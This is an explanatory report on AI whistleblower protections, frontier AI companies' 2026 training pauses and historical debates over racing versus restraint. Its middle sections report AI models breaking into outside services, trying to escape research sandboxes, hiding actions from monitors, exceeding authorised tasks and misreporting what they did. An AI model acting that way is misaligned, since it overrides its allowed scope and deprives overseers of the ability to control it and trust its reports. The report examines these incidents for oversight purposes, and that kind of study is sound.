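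The most damaging allegation concerns Coxon's account of his publicity. When a Fox News presenter asked whether he had worked with third parties, he answered "Not at all". The technology publication Pirate Wires later reported that a communications firm linked to AI-safety figures had helped arrange his media appearances. It said it had seen an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, neither Coxon nor the firm immediately responded. If Pirate Wires is right, his denial was misleading, which is a reason to treat his other statements about himself more carefully.

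A warning can be sincere even when its publicity is planned. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) believes Coxon's allies orchestrated the campaign but thinks the fear "seems heartfelt". He thinks Coxon was already worried about AI before he joined either company, which would make the popular story of a programmer suddenly alarmed by his work wrong.

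Coxon also gave up money by leaving. He told Axios he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. Critics quoted by Townhall claim he worked there for less than two months. If so, he saw less of the company, but he still left before his shares vested. The accusation of staging is mostly irrelevant to his main claim, because Hubinger confirmed under his own name that people at Anthropic hold the beliefs Coxon described.

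### What the law protects

American law has traditionally protected private employees who report that their employer broke the law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that California's older whistleblower statute doesn't protect employees who warn of a serious public danger that violates no existing law. This is a large gap for AI, because lawmakers have not yet written rules for many of the dangers that worry employees. Three newer measures partly close the gap.

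| Measure | What an employee may report | To whom | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the state's frontier AI law | The attorney general, federal authorities, or people at the company with authority to act | In force |
| EU whistleblower rules | A breach of the AI Act | The company or public authorities; the public in limited cases | Covers the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |
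| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A violation of federal law, a security weakness, or a failure to respond to a specific danger | The company or the federal government | A bill before Congress |

SB 53 also requires large developers to remind covered employees of their rights every year, provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, according to the text published by FindLaw. But the company doesn't have to explain why it disagrees with a report or stop work while it investigates.

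SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*, the risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the law protects only an unclearly defined subset of employees and excludes outside evaluators. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify. The law also doesn't list posting on social media as a protected way to raise concerns.

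A protected report helps only if the recipient can act on it. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* points out that officials who hear that a model has evaded its developer's control need to understand and test the claim. California's attorney general has announced plans to hire an AI expert, which is a start, but one person could not investigate several frontier developers.

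The EU's whistleblower rules cover contractors and job applicants as well as employees. A company with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. An employee can go public if the authorities fail to act, or straight away if the danger to the public is imminent. The rules protect only reports of breaches, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A company that ignored a danger might therefore break the law even if no rule mentioned that danger. How far the rules protect someone working in San Francisco is less clear.

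Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further than SB 53 by protecting warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without a threshold of 50 casualties. Sayidali and colleagues note that this standard has protected federal employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak. Their example is an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack and warned the government. Current law might not have protected that person, but Grassley's bill probably would have. The bill would also stop companies from forcing employees to take retaliation claims to private arbitration.

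Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a separate House bill could replace California's frontier safety law with federal rules. If Congress did this without including strong whistleblower terms, employees in California could have less protection than they do now.

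None of these measures clearly covers Coxon's complaint that a lawful race between companies would eventually make them careless. That is a judgement about policy, and it's hard to describe as a breach or a "specific" danger. Legislators have a reason to exclude some complaints of this kind, because a law that protected every disagreement about strategy would make ordinary management very difficult. For such disagreements, employees depend mainly on their company's own rules.

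### Speaking inside or outside the company

An employee who finds an urgent technical problem has strong reasons to raise it internally first. The warning can reach someone who can stop a run that day, and the employee can attach logs that they could not safely post online. Outsiders may misread a single alarming result, and an employee who resigns to publicise it loses access to later results.

Companies also have good reasons for confidentiality. A detailed account of how a model escaped its sandbox could help someone repeat the attack. Staff may write less honestly if they expect their messages to appear in a newspaper. When Congress demanded the Kabul message, Blinken similarly argued that releasing it could discourage diplomats from using the channel. A company preparing to sell shares must be careful about its public statements, as Anthropic was when Coxon resigned.

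The unilateralist's curse makes leaks of dangerous information a particular problem. If all of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees knew a dangerous secret, and each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly deciding to publish it, there would be a 99.5% chance that at least one of them would publish it. This is a good argument for limiting who knows such secrets and for punishing people who publish them.

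The risk of helping someone build a weapon is a poor reason to keep people's opinions secret, because knowing that a researcher thinks the company is moving too fast doesn't help anyone build one. Executives can also use confidentiality to hide embarrassing disagreements, and an internal channel is of little use to an employee whose complaint is about the people who run it. The public and its representatives have a stake in the risk, but they can't take part in a debate they don't know about.

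Protecting employees who raise concerns makes it much more likely that someone will report a danger. If ten people know about a faulty monitor and each has an independent 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 89%. If fear of retaliation lowers each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report falls to 40%.

The Right to Warn letter proposed a reasonable compromise. Employees would protect trade secrets and first use an internal or official channel if an adequate one existed. If none did, they could go public. The hard part is deciding what counts as adequate, and a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own channel.

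### What a good channel would guarantee

An AI company's dissent channel should accept disagreements about judgement as well as reports of broken rules. The NRC accepts both, which is the main advantage of its policy over those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees should also be able to file together, since a dissenter with an ally did better in the hidden-profile experiments and a group is harder to punish quietly.

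Someone who did not make the disputed decision should answer the objection. The NRC's panel is a good model, especially because it includes someone the employee has suggested. If the employee and the panel still disagree, the employee should be able to appeal to the board's safety committee. NASA's experience suggests that at least one senior person with no responsibility for the schedule should have the job of carrying a dissent upward.

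The government deadlines are too slow for a training run. A company could acknowledge an objection within a day and require a written answer within a week, or before the disputed step if that comes sooner. If the objection concerns severe harm and a reviewer finds it credible, work should stop until the answer arrives. Most objections won't need a stop, and if every objection triggered one, any employee could halt work by filing an objection.

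A promise not to retaliate needs to include financial protection. The company could let an objector's shares keep vesting while it investigates the objection, and never require employees to stay silent to keep vested shares. It could also show the board each year how the pay, promotions and departures of people who objected compare with those of similar colleagues. With only a few objections a year, the comparison could not prove retaliation statistically, but it would show directors which cases to look into.

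The evidence for these features comes mostly from a few well-known cases, and nobody has run an experiment comparing one dissent channel with another. Companies could improve the evidence by publishing how many objections they receive, how long they take to answer them, and how many objections change a decision. A low number of objections could mean that staff have few worries or that they don't trust the channel. An anonymous survey asking staff whether they had held back a serious concern in the past year would help distinguish the two.

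## What happened when AI companies paused or held models back in 2026?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic did some of what their worried employees wanted, for a few weeks at a time. OpenAI stopped parts of its training twice and cancelled a release. Anthropic argued in August that it didn't need to pause, but by November it had delayed a training run and stopped releasing new frontier models.

### OpenAI's summer pauses

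The first pause affected only OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI disclosed on 20 July that it had paused their access to its model for long tasks after failures that its tests had missed. It then used those failures to build new tests.

In July, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and four other services. This attack led to a much wider pause. OpenAI immediately paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers fairly quickly restored a safer way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume. The company also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments and monitored more of its work.

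On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, which had no part in the July attack, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development at that level, so the company slowed work on the model and delayed its release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration.

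OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August in the past tense and without dates, so the pause was probably over before the public heard about it. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller runs continued, and many Astra jobs had to wait until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment jobs. The announcement doesn't name who made these decisions. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Altman explained them on X, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

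The large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that new safety and security requirements were in place by then, though some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. Ten days earlier, the company had said it wanted more evidence of alignment before proceeding. The evidence it published included a test in which models could try to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving very hard tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, made such attempts in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra made none. However, the paused run was for future versions of Astra, so Astra's results were only indirect evidence about the model the run would produce.

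OpenAI did not estimate the total cost, but wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Continued monitoring may set research back more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. With a fixed number of chips, a job that consisted entirely of monitored work would get through only 1/1.2, or 83%, as much. Over a year, that would be like losing two months, compared with 25 days in total for OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026. The real loss is smaller, because training also uses computing to update the model, and the 20% does not apply to that part.

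### Eleven days in September

About three weeks after the large run restarted, a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused much more than it had in the summer. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes a halt to training, evaluation and tool-based use of the company's most capable models.

Early reports disagreed about why OpenAI paused. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer that OpenAI had just disclosed, while other outlets linked it to the September incident. OpenAI's dates support the link to the September incident. The company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to its statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security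 concerns*. That means the pause began on about 20 September, the day of the incident.

OpenAI had said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which left it to decide how much confidence was enough. It had teams of AI agents attack its research systems, and they found previously unknown weaknesses, which staff repaired. OpenAI concluded that none of these weaknesses gave agents an easy way to get online without being detected by its monitors. This is reassuring about easy routes, but a more capable model might find a harder one.

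The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, had published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

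### The release OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch it in October and was expected to add it to ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. In some internal tests, the model had not accurately reported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first.

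*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that there is always a trade-off in safety and alignment and that the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. She described the bar only in words, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell.

Four weeks earlier, *Path to Astra* had called GPT-6 Astra the company's most aligned model to date, partly because it stayed within its authorised scope much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The next version was worse at this. Good results for one model are therefore weak evidence about its successor, even one with almost the same name.

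The decision meant OpenAI lost a launch the day before its annual developers' conference, but it still had new products to sell. It had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the previous week, and a spokesperson said more models would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. OpenAI released both while it was pausing the training of its most capable models.

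### Anthropic's change of course

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing. But Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, Axios reported.

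Anthropic was more cautious in practice than this suggests. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. If those weeks had already passed, some of Anthropic's training was on hold while it argued that it had no need to pause. The two would have been consistent, since stopping some risky exercises is much narrower than stopping work on its most capable models. But anyone who read just the headlines in mid-August would have thought that only OpenAI had stopped anything.

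From April, Anthropic also transferred about 150 product engineers to security, according to Fortune (2026). That is roughly 3% of the workforce it had by November. The company cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and built a monitor that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person.

The largest delay came in November, when Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted this and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by then. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic was using the time to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment. It was also setting up computing systems to better protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model,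 from theft. Amodei said the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. That figure is hard to interpret because it doesn't separate serious flaws from trivial ones.

Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei called these delays costly. Scripps News notes that the company had still released new models in recent months, including updates to its strongest lines, Mythos and Fable. How much the pause restrains Anthropic therefore depends partly on whether the company counts a model as new or as an update.

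Amodei argues in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that a six-week delay is "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the finished model also arrives six weeks late, Anthropic would lose half of a three-month lead over an American rival, or between about an eighth and a quarter of its lead over China. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. At that pace, a six-week delay would lose about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

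Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might build the technology first. thezvi thinks Amodei should say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would, fear of rivals limits Anthropic's delays, but otherwise an agreement with rivals might lengthen them only a little.

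### The 14-day wait

Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research, whatever the model's tests show. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Global News sees the shorter period as a sign of the pressure AI companies face from investors and rivals. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

The rule slows research by less than 14 days, because researchers can continue with the previous model. If the new model would let them work *g* times as fast, a wait of *w* days sets them back by:

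*w* × (1 − 1/*g*) days

For a model that speeds up research by 25%, *g* is 1.25, and a 14-day wait delays research by 2.8 days. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 days. If the model doubled the speed of research, the delays would be 7 days and 30 to 45 days. The rule therefore causes little delay while each model is only slightly more useful than the last, and more if models begin to speed up research dramatically, which is the danger Amodei wants to guard against. It causes no delay if Anthropic would have spent those two weeks testing the model anyway.

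### Meta's delay and Google's launches

Meta also delayed a model. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported in September that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had cited the delay while implying that the industry did not need to slow down together, in effect arguing that companies can make such decisions for themselves. Much less is public about Meta's delay than about OpenAI's or Anthropic's, so it is weak support for his argument.

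Google kept launching models. It released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September and announced Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model, on 30 September, according to iClarified and 9to5Google. Google initially restricted who could use Argon, so it partly held that model back.

| Company and activity | What set it off | How long it lasted | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | July security incident | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
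| OpenAI: parts of Astra's development, and its release | Possible Critical rating | From 7 August to early September | Safeguards that the *Preparedness Framework* requires |
| OpenAI: largest reinforcement learning run | July incident and Astra's cyber abilities | Until 28 August | More evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | September security incident | 11 days, until 1 October | Confidence in additional safeguards |
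| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Release cancelled | A safety bar described only in words |
| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Followed security incidents during testing | Several weeks | No measurable condition reported |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | A precaution, according to Amodei | At least six weeks, until January | Satisfaction with safety and security progress |
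| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Concern that safety would fall behind development | Still in force on 30 November | Safety measures that keep up with development |
| Meta: launch of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Not reported | Not reported |

### Incidents stopped more work than triggers did

Only the Astra slowdown clearly came from a threshold the company had published in advance. The threshold worked well in one respect, because OpenAI acted when it could not rule out the Critical level, more than three weeks before confirming it. The two training pauses came after models had accessed systems they should not have been able to reach. A capability threshold might not have prevented either incident, since both also depended on weaknesses in the company's test environments.

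The July attack seems to have changed minds when earlier warnings had not. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the attack began a broader shift in how AI companies thought about building larger models safely. Dan Shipper, who runs the software and media company Every, told Axios that researchers were worried because the problem was more widespread and longer-lasting than they first thought.

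Anthropic's November delay is the main exception, if Amodei's account is right. It suggests that a company can stop as a precaution, but the decision followed a summer of incidents at several companies, including Anthropic.

### The companies judged their own restarts

OpenAI promises to slow or stop whenever it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk, and cites the summer pause as an example. OpenAI itself decides what is unacceptable, and Anthropic will likewise decide for itself in January whether it is satisfied. None of the conditions in the table includes a number that a reviewer could check.

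In October, OpenAI could easily have published how many times its agents tried to escape after the repairs and how many attempts succeeded, because it had just run the tests. Those numbers would not have helped anyone repeat an attack.

The companies disclosed these decisions late, which made them harder to check and gave outsiders little chance to influence them. OpenAI announced its two-week pause when it was probably already over, and announced its October restart three weeks after it happened. Anthropic did better because its share prospectus mentioned a training delay in October, but Amodei explained the delay only on 30 November, when the run should already have begun.

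### Did rivals use the time?

Rivals launched models while OpenAI was paused. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the September pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before it ended. But both companies must have done most of the training before the pause began, so these launches don't show that anyone sped up because OpenAI had stopped.

The companies would find it hard to prove such an effect even with full access to one another's records. The eleven-day pause was short compared with the normal variation in a training schedule, and OpenAI kept working on its existing products. OpenAI wrote in November that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", which is plausible, but it didn't say how much it had lost or to whom. A six-month pause would be a much harder test of the fear of being overtaken than anything companies tried in 2026.

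Some evidence suggests that pauses can spread. Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and in September Altman and Amodei both called for the industry to slow down. The timing could also be explained by both companies reacting to the same incidents.

### Praise and suspicion

Helen Toner, who voted to fire Altman in 2023, praised OpenAI's August pause as a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. She argued that pacing should mean giving companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, rather than imposing a fixed delay. By that test, an 11-day pause could be long enough and a six-month pause too short. But someone has to be able to tell when companies have met the standards.

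Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, also told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, and that even more of its researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other prominent safety figures. A pause that helps keep researchers is partly in the company's own interest, but safety advocates should welcome that motive, because it gives the company another reason not to ignore dangers. Freedman was less sure that the effort would last, since that would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

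A more damaging suspicion is that companies pause when they have little to lose. A company short of computing power might be unable to start a large training run on time anyway, and calling the delay a safety measure would make it look responsible. Anthropic's November delay could be an example, because the company was setting up new computing systems during the same weeks. But it could equally have been setting them up for the reason it gave, which was to make its models harder to steal.

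The other version of the charge concerns share listings. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for one in August, when a visible pause could reassure investors and officials after a frightening summer. A delay could also worry investors who were paying for growth, but Anthropic's did not seem to mind. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay, WPXI reports. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially as investors already knew from the prospectus to expect a delay, but it suggests that executives may overestimate how much a short delay would hurt the share price.

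The companies' actions during the pauses are better evidence than their possible motives. OpenAI's September tests found weaknesses it had not known about, which it repaired before restarting. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had also shifted resources towards safety in August. To answer the accusation about computing power, a company could publish how many chips it had reserved for a paused run and how it used them instead. The pause was a sacrifice if most of the chips ran safety tests or stood idle, but it may have increased revenue if the company used them to serve paying customers.

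## How did governments decide between racing and restraint before AI?

Governments argued about whether to race or hold back long before AI companies did. They have since declassified many of the memos, minutes and recordings, so historians can compare what officials said at the time with what they later claimed.

*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), by the political scientist Graham Allison, offers two alternatives to the common description of a government as one person weighing pros and cons. The first is that large organisations follow their own routines, which limit a leader's choices. The second is that officials in different posts bargain with one another, and the result may be a policy that none of them would have chosen alone. Allison described this as "compromise, coalition, competition, and confusion among government officials", as quoted by Wikisum, a collection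 of readers' notes on political science.

Later critics, whose arguments Wikisum also summarises, objected that Allison's account of bargaining neglects hierarchy. A president can overrule or dismiss a cabinet secretary, so the two do not bargain as equals.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

In September 1949, President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, ending the American monopoly. Lewis Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme. He soon proposed an intensive effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. In the Super, an atomic bomb would ignite deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, and adding more deuterium would make the explosion as large as anyone wanted.

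The commission put the question to a panel of scientific advisers led by Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Eight of its nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October. Their briefers included two physicists, the diplomat George Kennan and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*.

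The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but every member present opposed an all-out programme. They also recommended preparing to make more atomic bombs and adapting them for the battlefield, so they were not against nuclear weapons in general.

Six of the eight, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to not building the Super. They wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and that the country could answer a Soviet Super with its large stock of atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the weapon just as strongly in a separate annex, but they wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, even without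 inspectors.

On 9 November, the Atomic Energy Commission sent Truman its own memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). Three commissioners opposed building the bomb at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and, if that failed, to build it as long as the Defense Department agreed.

All five agreed that the Soviet Union could probably build a Super about as quickly as the United States, and that by 1956 the weapon might add little to the area American forces could destroy. They disagreed about the political effects, and more technical evidence would not have settled that disagreement. David Lilienthal, the chairman, feared that much of the world would conclude that the United States had resigned itself to war. Dean feared that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. Henry Smyth pointed out that Truman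 could reverse a decision not to build it more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

Truman then asked three people to advise him. According to Oxford University Press, Lilienthal was initially opposed, Defence Secretary Louis Johnson was in favour, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson was undecided. McGeorge Bundy, who was President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books that the committee met only twice, because its first meeting was so stormy that Acheson decided to negotiate with the other two separately. Bundy wrote that Acheson removed a paragraph that would have postponed the decision on development, to satisfy Johnson, and added a wider review of military and diplomatic policy to satisfy Lilienthal.

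This is the kind of bargaining Allison described, but it had little effect on Truman. Johnson had sent a paper by the Joint Chiefs directly to him, and by 19 January 1950 Truman had told Acheson that it made sense. The committee reported to Truman on 31 January in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. In Bundy's account, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, everyone nodded, and he said "we have no choice".

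Truman ordered the wider review the same day he approved the hydrogen bomb. The resulting National Security Council report, *NSC 68*, quotes the committee's question about whether a programme to find out if the bomb would work might prejudge the more fundamental decisions. Truman didn't wait for an answer. In public, he said only that the commission would "continue its work" on atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, according to the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). In March, he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

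### The option nobody showed Truman

Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the two options he had, building the hydrogen bomb or renouncing it unilaterally. But nobody had developed Fermi and Rabi's idea into a third option, in which the United States would propose a ban on testing hydrogen bombs while its scientists continued their theoretical work. Neither country could be sure its bomb worked without testing it, and the Americans had just detected a Soviet atomic test from outside Soviet territory.

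Secrecy was one reason the idea failed. The advisers followed orders not to discuss their report, while supporters of the bomb lobbied the Pentagon and Congress. Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, did not know how many atomic bombs his own country had. Truman also wanted to decide before a public debate began.

Personal hostility probably made a compromise harder to reach. On 21 October, Oppenheimer said that exploring the Super was unavoidable, but by the end of the month he opposed developing it at all. Bundy suspects that disgust with the lobbying pushed Oppenheimer into a position that was easy to reject. He also thinks Lilienthal's dislike of Strauss stopped him from looking for a compromise. Bundy objects that no one studied a test ban, though he doesn't claim that Stalin would have accepted one.

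In 1954, the government used Oppenheimer's opposition against him at hearings on whether he could keep his access to nuclear secrets. He testified that the committee had not meant its opposition to be permanent. The commission's lawyer then read him the sentence "We believe a super bomb should never be produced", according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. The lawyer also challenged his claim that the committee had been united. Glenn Seaborg, who missed the meeting, had written to Oppenheimer beforehand that he could not conclude the country should hold back.

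The commission, which Strauss now chaired, withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance, partly for other reasons, including his past associations with communists. But the chairman of the hearing board also wrote that anyone advising on such policy should be genuinely convinced that the country needed the strongest possible offensive forces. That would have given scientists who doubted the next weapon good reason to keep quiet.

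### Would waiting have been safe?

The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, with an explosion equivalent to 10 million tons of TNT. The Soviet Union tested a much weaker, only partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. York, a physicist who had directed a nuclear weapons laboratory, used these dates to work out what might have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice.

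In York's worst plausible case, the Americans would have begun a full programme only after the Soviet test of August 1953. If they had then taken as long as they did after January 1950, they would have tested a hydrogen bomb in April 1956, five months after the Soviet Union. York thinks the Americans might have tested one by September 1955, with better computers and more experimental results. Either country would then have needed years to produce many bombs, and the United States had more factories and far more atomic bombs. York thinks it more likely that the Soviet Union would also have taken longer, perhaps testing in 1957 or 1958, because it would have had no American test to learn from.

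Bundy accepts the technical argument but thinks no president could have survived the political damage if the Soviet Union had got the hydrogen bomb first. York's later dates are also uncertain. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* gives three possible explanations for how Soviet scientists found the decisive design in 1954: they rediscovered it in an old spy report, received a new tip, or thought of it themselves. If they thought of it themselves, the lack of an American test might have delayed them less than York expects.

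Andrei Sakharov, who devised the first Soviet thermonuclear design, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. That is a serious objection to the majority's hope of setting an example, but less so to York's argument, which assumes that the Soviet Union would have gone ahead anyway.

The Soviet leaders also reacted to a mistaken picture of their rival. In 1948, they took a report from Klaus Fuchs, their main atomic spy, as proof of an intensive American effort to build a hydrogen bomb, and strengthened their own project. The American project had a low priority at the time.

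### The Cuban missile crisis, 1962

On 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned from spy-plane photographs that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. He gathered a group of advisers, later called the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. It included Bundy, the president's brother Robert, the secretaries of state and defence, the head of the CIA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They kept the discovery secret for six days while they argued about what to do.

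On the first day, most of Kennedy's advisers favoured an air strike, and Kennedy said they would certainly have to destroy the missiles. They grew less confident as they examined the plan. The generals could not promise to hit every missile, and they also wanted to attack airfields and other targets, so the plan grew from a limited strike to hundreds of sorties. George Ball, a senior diplomat, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, suggested a naval blockade, which could not remove the missiles already in Cuba but would still allow a strike later.

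The advisers split into groups, wrote out the case for each option and criticised one another's papers. Kennedy chose the blockade on 20 October. The next day, an Air Force general told him that even a successful strike would probably destroy only 90% of the known missiles. If Kennedy had acted on the first day's opinions, he would almost certainly have bombed Cuba. The extra days of discussion probably mattered more than any debating method.

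President Kennedy had secretly recorded many of the meetings, and historians published a large set of transcripts in 1997. The tapes contradict parts of *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, which portrays him as an early opponent of an attack. On the first day, Robert Kennedy asked whether the United States could find or stage an incident to justify an invasion.

The tapes also changed the story of how the crisis ended. On 27 October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded that the United States remove its own missiles from Turkey. On the tapes, Kennedy argues for hours that most people would think the trade reasonable, while most of his advisers resist it. In the traditional account, he cleverly ignored the demand and accepted an earlier, milder offer. On the evening of the 27th, he met a smaller group and sent his brother to promise the Soviet ambassador privately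 that the missiles in Turkey would be removed. Khrushchev backed down the next day. Most of ExComm did not know about the promise, and those who did hid it for years.

Allison's bargaining model therefore explains the blockade better than the settlement. McNamara, Robert Kennedy and others formed a coalition and won over colleagues, but the president made the final concession against the advice of most of the group and largely without its knowledge. Bernstein goes further in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, arguing that even the 1999 edition of Allison's book fails to explain the crisis. The tapes are also incomplete, because Kennedy did not record several important meetings between 17 and 20 October, when the group was moving towards a blockade.

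Kennedy listened to people who disagreed with him, but his circle did not always treat them well. General Curtis LeMay told him that a blockade was almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler at Munich, but kept his job. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, suggested giving up bases, including the ones in Turkey, and colleagues attacked him for it. After the crisis, an anonymous official told a magazine that "Adlai wanted a Munich", although Kennedy had secretly made a similar trade.

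Neither side in ExComm knew how dangerous an invasion would have been. American intelligence thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, but there were more than 40,000, and they had roughly 100 short-range nuclear warheads they could have used against a landing force.

### Nixon gives up biological weapons, 1969

By the late 1960s, both superpowers had advanced biological weapons. The American programme had a research laboratory in Maryland and an open-air test site in Utah (Tucker and Mahan, 2009, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*). In 1968, thousands of sheep died near the Utah site after a test of nerve gas, a chemical weapon. Congress and the public began asking questions about both chemical and biological weapons.

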